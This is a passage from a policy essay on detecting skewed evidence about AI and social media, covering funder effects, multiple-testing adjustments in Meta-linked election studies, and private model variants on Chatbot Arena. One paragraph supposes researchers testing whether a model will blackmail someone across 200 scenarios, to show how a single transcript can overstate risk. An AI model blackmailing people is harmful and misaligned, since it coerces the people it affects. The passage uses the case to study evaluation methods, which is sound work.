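The fund could instead pay for 25 assessments and four $10 million studies of how AI affects its users. If revenue were half as large and assessments cost twice as much, it could afford only 11 assessments and no user studies.

A developer with revenue of $500 million would pay $500,000, a quarter of the cost of one assessment. Pooling the money would let the fund assess a small developer's dangerous model without charging that developer the full cost.

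The fund might run out of evaluators before money. If each assessment took three people a full year, 45 assessments would need 135 people with the right skills and no recent ties to the companies.

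## Signs that evidence is being skewed and how to test them

New laws would take years to improve the evidence about AI, and until then officials have to judge what they already have. The history of earlier industries points to nine signs that evidence may be skewed. Each could have an innocent explanation, so none is proof.

| What an outsider would see | Data needed to test it | Innocent explanation |
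|---|---|---|
| Results divide by funder | Every study of one question, with its funder, method and conclusion | Companies pay for a different type of study, or their product really is better |
| Authors have undeclared ties | CVs, grant lists, past co-authors and the journal's rules | Authors forget, or do not think an old collaboration matters |
| Unfavourable results are missing | A count of all the studies begun | Some studies fail for technical reasons |
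| Research moves from the product's design to its users | Topics of papers by year and funder | Data about users are easier to get |
| A company grants or withdraws access according to findings | Dates of access decisions, for friendly and critical researchers alike | Privacy law, cost, or a researcher who broke the terms |
| The company knew long before the public | Dated internal documents and the earliest public source | Staff were still checking a doubtful result |
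| Harms face a stricter standard than benefits | Thresholds and number of tests in both kinds of study | The studies had different designs or came from different years |
| Outside checks contradict a company's self-assessment | The same test, run by someone else on the same version | The two tests used different versions or settings |
| The company or its allies attack critics | The criticisms, who paid for them, and how the same people treat friendly studies | The critic made a real mistake |

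### Simple tests

Legg and colleagues applied the funder test to their own review of corporate influence. Five of the 68 publications they reviewed had authors who declared industry funding or a related conflict of interest. They analysed these five separately and found no substantive differences from the rest, though five publications are too few to reveal subtle differences.

Research on leaving Facebook also passes the test, because Meta's funding did not produce a result more favourable to Facebook. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025), part of the election project Meta paid for, found that leaving Facebook improved well-being by 0.06 standard deviations. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* describes a similar experiment in France in 2022, and gives an average gain of 0.05 standard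 deviations when its result is pooled with earlier studies.

Undeclared ties are harder to count. Meta's research blog lists more than a thousand people who received its grants or fellowships, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged the company's funding. This gap only hints at undeclared ties, because it compares a count of people with a count of papers. The later study of 295 papers is a much better test because its researchers searched for each author's ties. Some authors named a technology company as a funder and still declared no competing interests, which looks more like confusion about the rules than an attempt to hide them.

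To test whether access depends on findings, an investigator needs to compare renewal rates for researchers who published unfavourable findings and those who didn't. Suppose a company shares data with 40 research groups, and 10 of them publish unfavourable findings. The next year it renews access for 27 of the other 30 groups, but for only 4 of the 10. If findings made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 300. The investigator would still have to check whether the 6 excluded groups had broken the terms of access. A company may also never need to exclude anyone, because researchers who fear losing access may avoid publishing unfavourable findings.

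An outside check can undermine a company's self-assessment without finding an error in it. Twitter's researchers reported that users shared misleading posts less after other users had attached a correction. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that the study measured sharing only after the correction appeared, when most of the sharing had already happened. Measuring all the sharing would have shown a much smaller reduction.

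Attacks on critics are a sign of skew mainly when the attacker is inconsistent. If a company's consultant dismisses a critical study because it followed only 200 people, an investigator can check whether the consultant has praised favourable studies of 100. Legg and colleagues also list more personal tactics, such as monitoring opponents and getting scientists removed from positions of power, which are harder to explain as ordinary scientific debate. Accusations against people who agree with a company need the same caution, as the false suspicions about Jonathan Haidt's critics showed.

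### A stricter standard for harm than for benefit

Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that research linked to Meta has used looser statistical standards for benefits than for harms. Their main example comes from the studies of the 2020 American election.

In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users who were willing to leave the platform for money. They paid 27 per cent to stay away for the six weeks before the election and the rest to stay away for one week. They scored a vote for Donald Trump as 1, a vote for Joe Biden as −1 and anything else as 0. Staying away for six weeks rather than one lowered the average score by 0.026, equivalent to 1.3 per cent of participants switching from Trump to Biden.

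The p-value was 0.015. This means that if leaving Facebook made no difference to votes, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 15 of every 1,000 such experiments. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

But the study had 16 main tests, eight for each platform. If neither platform had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 56 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁶) of at least one p-value below 0.05. Allcott and colleagues therefore adjusted their p-values to control the false discovery rate, the share of false alarms to expect among the results a study calls significant. The simplest way to do this is to rank the p-values from smallest to largest, multiply each by the number of tests and divide it by its rank. The Trump result ranked third, which gives

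0.015 × 16 ÷ 3 = 0.08.

Allcott and colleagues used a refinement of this method and got an adjusted value of 0.076. They had registered a threshold of 0.05 for adjusted values before they had any data, so they reported the result as not significant.

By contrast, Meta counted p-values below 0.1 as significant in a paper on well-being and used the usual 0.05 threshold in its studies of voter turnout. The raw result on Trump votes would have met either standard, and even the adjusted p-value is below 0.1.

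The number of tests is a good reason for the adjustment, and the same rule applied to every outcome, whichever side it helped. People who left Facebook took less part in politics, a result favourable to the platform, and this result easily remained statistically significant after adjustment. Two unfavourable results did not. People who left became slightly less polarised in their feelings about the parties (p = 0.049 before adjustment, 0.189 after) and slightly better at telling true stories from false ones (p = 0.012 before, 0.132 after).

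The vote result may also be partly due to chance. Leaving Facebook hardly changed people's opinion of Trump, and from that small change Allcott and colleagues would have expected votes to shift by only about 0.008. They were open about the result, mentioning it in the paper's abstract and saying the effect would be large enough to matter in a close election. Gentzkow drew attention to it again in an article by SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research.

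Any double standard would therefore lie in Meta's research as a whole. To check for one, someone would have to collect all the Meta-linked studies, note how many outcomes each tested, and apply a single rule to all of them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare only a handful of studies, and some of the differences between them are reasonable. *Social influence and political mobilization* describes a 2010 experiment in which Facebook showed voting reminders to 61 million users, directly leading about 60,000 more people to vote. A study like this, with one main question, needs an adjustment less than a study with 16. The looser threshold of 0.1 for well-being is harder to defend.

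### Twenty-seven private tests

AI has an unusually clear case of missing results. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which people type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected 5,864 of these contests between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta then made one model public, which ranked second.

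If all 27 variants were equally good, their scores would still differ, because each depends on which people happened to vote and what they asked. A single score has about a 2 per cent chance of landing at least two standard deviations above the true value, but the best of 27 has a 46 per cent chance. According to a table from the University of Washington, the best of 27 exceeds the true value by an average of 1.998 standard deviations. The average is 0.56 for the best of 2 and 1.54 for the best of 10.

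Singh and colleagues measured the noise by entering the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. With that much noise, choosing the highest scorer from 27 equally good models would add about 21 points to its score. A model with a real 21-point lead would be expected to win only 53 per cent of its contests, so the difference would hardly matter to users, but it could move a model up several places.

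Meta's variants probably differed in quality, in which case the winner's lead was partly real. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* makes this point. It adds that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, that any developer could test several variants, and that LMArena had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. It also notes that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. They did, but a developer could still publish the luckier score.

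The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues report that testing 10 variants adds about 100 points in a simulation, but elsewhere say that 20 variants add about 50. For 10 variants to add 100 points, the standard deviation of their scores would have to be about 65, six times the noise in the experiment with identical models. LMArena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That implies noise of about 5 points. Since noise halves when the number of votes quadruples, LMArena's estimate is compatible with the experiment. It is also a better guide than the simulation to how much luck can add.

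New votes dilute the luck further. If a score combines 3,000 lucky votes from before release with 3,000 fresh ones, about half of the advantage remains. LMArena, now called Arena, promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 models at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived. By 30 April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* policy treated the score of any model tested anonymously before release as preliminary until the model had enough fresh votes. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of 243 models had quietly stopped appearing in contests, while the official list had only 47.

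These changes address most of the score inflation but not the missing results. Developers can still test several unreleased models, receive the results privately and withdraw a model partway through. The policy does not require Arena to publish how many variants each developer tried.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the study's authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, which they disclosed. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena now earns money from paid evaluations at a rate of $100 million a year. Every major AI lab uses the leaderboard.

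### Claims that overstate ability or danger

Lead and tobacco companies hid harm, but an AI company can also gain by making its models look stronger than they are. Meta later acknowledged that it had entered a version of its Llama 4 chatbot optimised for the leaderboard. The Decoder reports that the ordinary version did significantly worse. The difference came from testing one product and releasing another, not from luck.

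Developers can also train for a test. When Singh and colleagues took 70 per cent of a model's fine-tuning data from Chatbot Arena, its success rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to Chatbot Arena's leaderboard. Either way, a buyer should check whether a model also does well on tests its developer could not have prepared for.

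Claims of danger need the same checks. Suppose researchers place a model in 200 invented situations to see if it will blackmail someone, and it has a 1 per cent chance of doing so in each. They have an 87 per cent chance of seeing blackmail at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). If they publish only a transcript of the blackmail, it will be genuine but will greatly exaggerate how often the model behaves this way. Looking for rare failures is a good reason to run many tests, but readers need to know how many situations the researchers tried, how they chose them, and whether anyone else got the same result.

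The funder test also applies to warnings. Safety organisations depend on donors who worry about AI, and companies that sell safeguards benefit from alarm. If these groups give higher estimates of danger than other researchers, the money may have influenced them, but people who think a danger is large are also more likely to spend their careers on it. It is therefore more useful to check their methods than to guess their motives. For example, METR published the range of figures that other reasonable analyses gave for Anthropic's speed-up, so readers could see that it had not simply picked the most dramatic one.

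### Adding up several weak signs

A sign is informative only if it is more common in skewed records than in fair ones. About half of prominent social media papers have an author with a disclosable tie, so one such tie is very weak evidence of skew.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a record is skewed, which is odds of 1 to 4. The official then finds three signs, each twice as likely in a skewed record as in a fair one. If the signs are independent, each doubles the odds:

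1/4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2.

Odds of 2 to 1 are a probability of 67 per cent. Three weak signs have turned an unlikely suspicion into a probable one.

The calculation fails if the signs have the same cause. Suppose a platform closes its data tools to outsiders. Independent researchers can no longer study how its ranking works, so they study users instead, and harms take longer to become public. An observer could count the closure, the shift in research and the delay as three signs, but the shift and the delay would probably follow from the closure even if the company's only motive was privacy. They add almost nothing to the evidence of intent from the closure itself, so the official should double the odds only once, which gives 33 per cent. Similarly, five news articles about one leaked memo count as one piece of evidence.

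For each new sign, the official should ask how much more likely it is in a skewed record than in a fair one, given the signs already found. Proof of skew would not settle whether the product is harmful, because a company can hide unfavourable studies of a product that later turns out to be safe.

Finding no signs of skew means little when a company's files are closed. Suppose that a skewed record shows a visible sign 10 per cent of the time if the files are closed and 80 per cent of the time if they are open, and that a fair record shows a misleading sign 5 per cent of the time in either case. An official who initially puts the chance of skew at 20 per cent and then sees nothing suspicious should lower it to 19 per cent if the files are closed and to 5 per cent if they are open. DuPont would have looked fairly clean to an outsider in 1990, when its 1981 finding of PFOA in a newborn's cord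 blood was still secret.

### What to check first

A reader with only public documents can start with the checks that take least time:

1. Find out who paid for the study and who supplied the data, then compare the declared interests with the authors' CVs.
2. Look for a plan registered in advance, and compare its main outcomes with those in the paper. A plan helps less if the company could see the data first. One of the 2020 election studies also disclosed about three dozen departures from its plan.
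3. Ask how many studies, model versions or test runs the published result came from. If nobody says, treat the best score as too high.
4. Compare the result with independent studies that used similar methods.
5. Apply one statistical standard to the harms and the benefits.
6. Read the strongest criticism and the company's reply, and check whether the dispute is about facts or about motives.

The third check will often fail, because only the company or its contractor knows how many studies the company began. A regulator with legal powers could demand a list of them all, with dates and the reasons for abandoning any. It could then ask outside laboratories and leaderboards for their own lists, since a study missing from one list may appear in another. Arena, for instance, must know how many private variants each developer has tested.

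A regulator could also obtain the raw data and repeat the analysis, compare drafts of a risk report with the published version, and question staff under oath about when they first knew of a problem. Records of data requests would show whether critics got worse access than friends. These checks would not produce results from studies the company decided not to run. The regulator would have to look for signs of those studies in rejected proposals and legal advice, where privilege allows, or order the studies itself.
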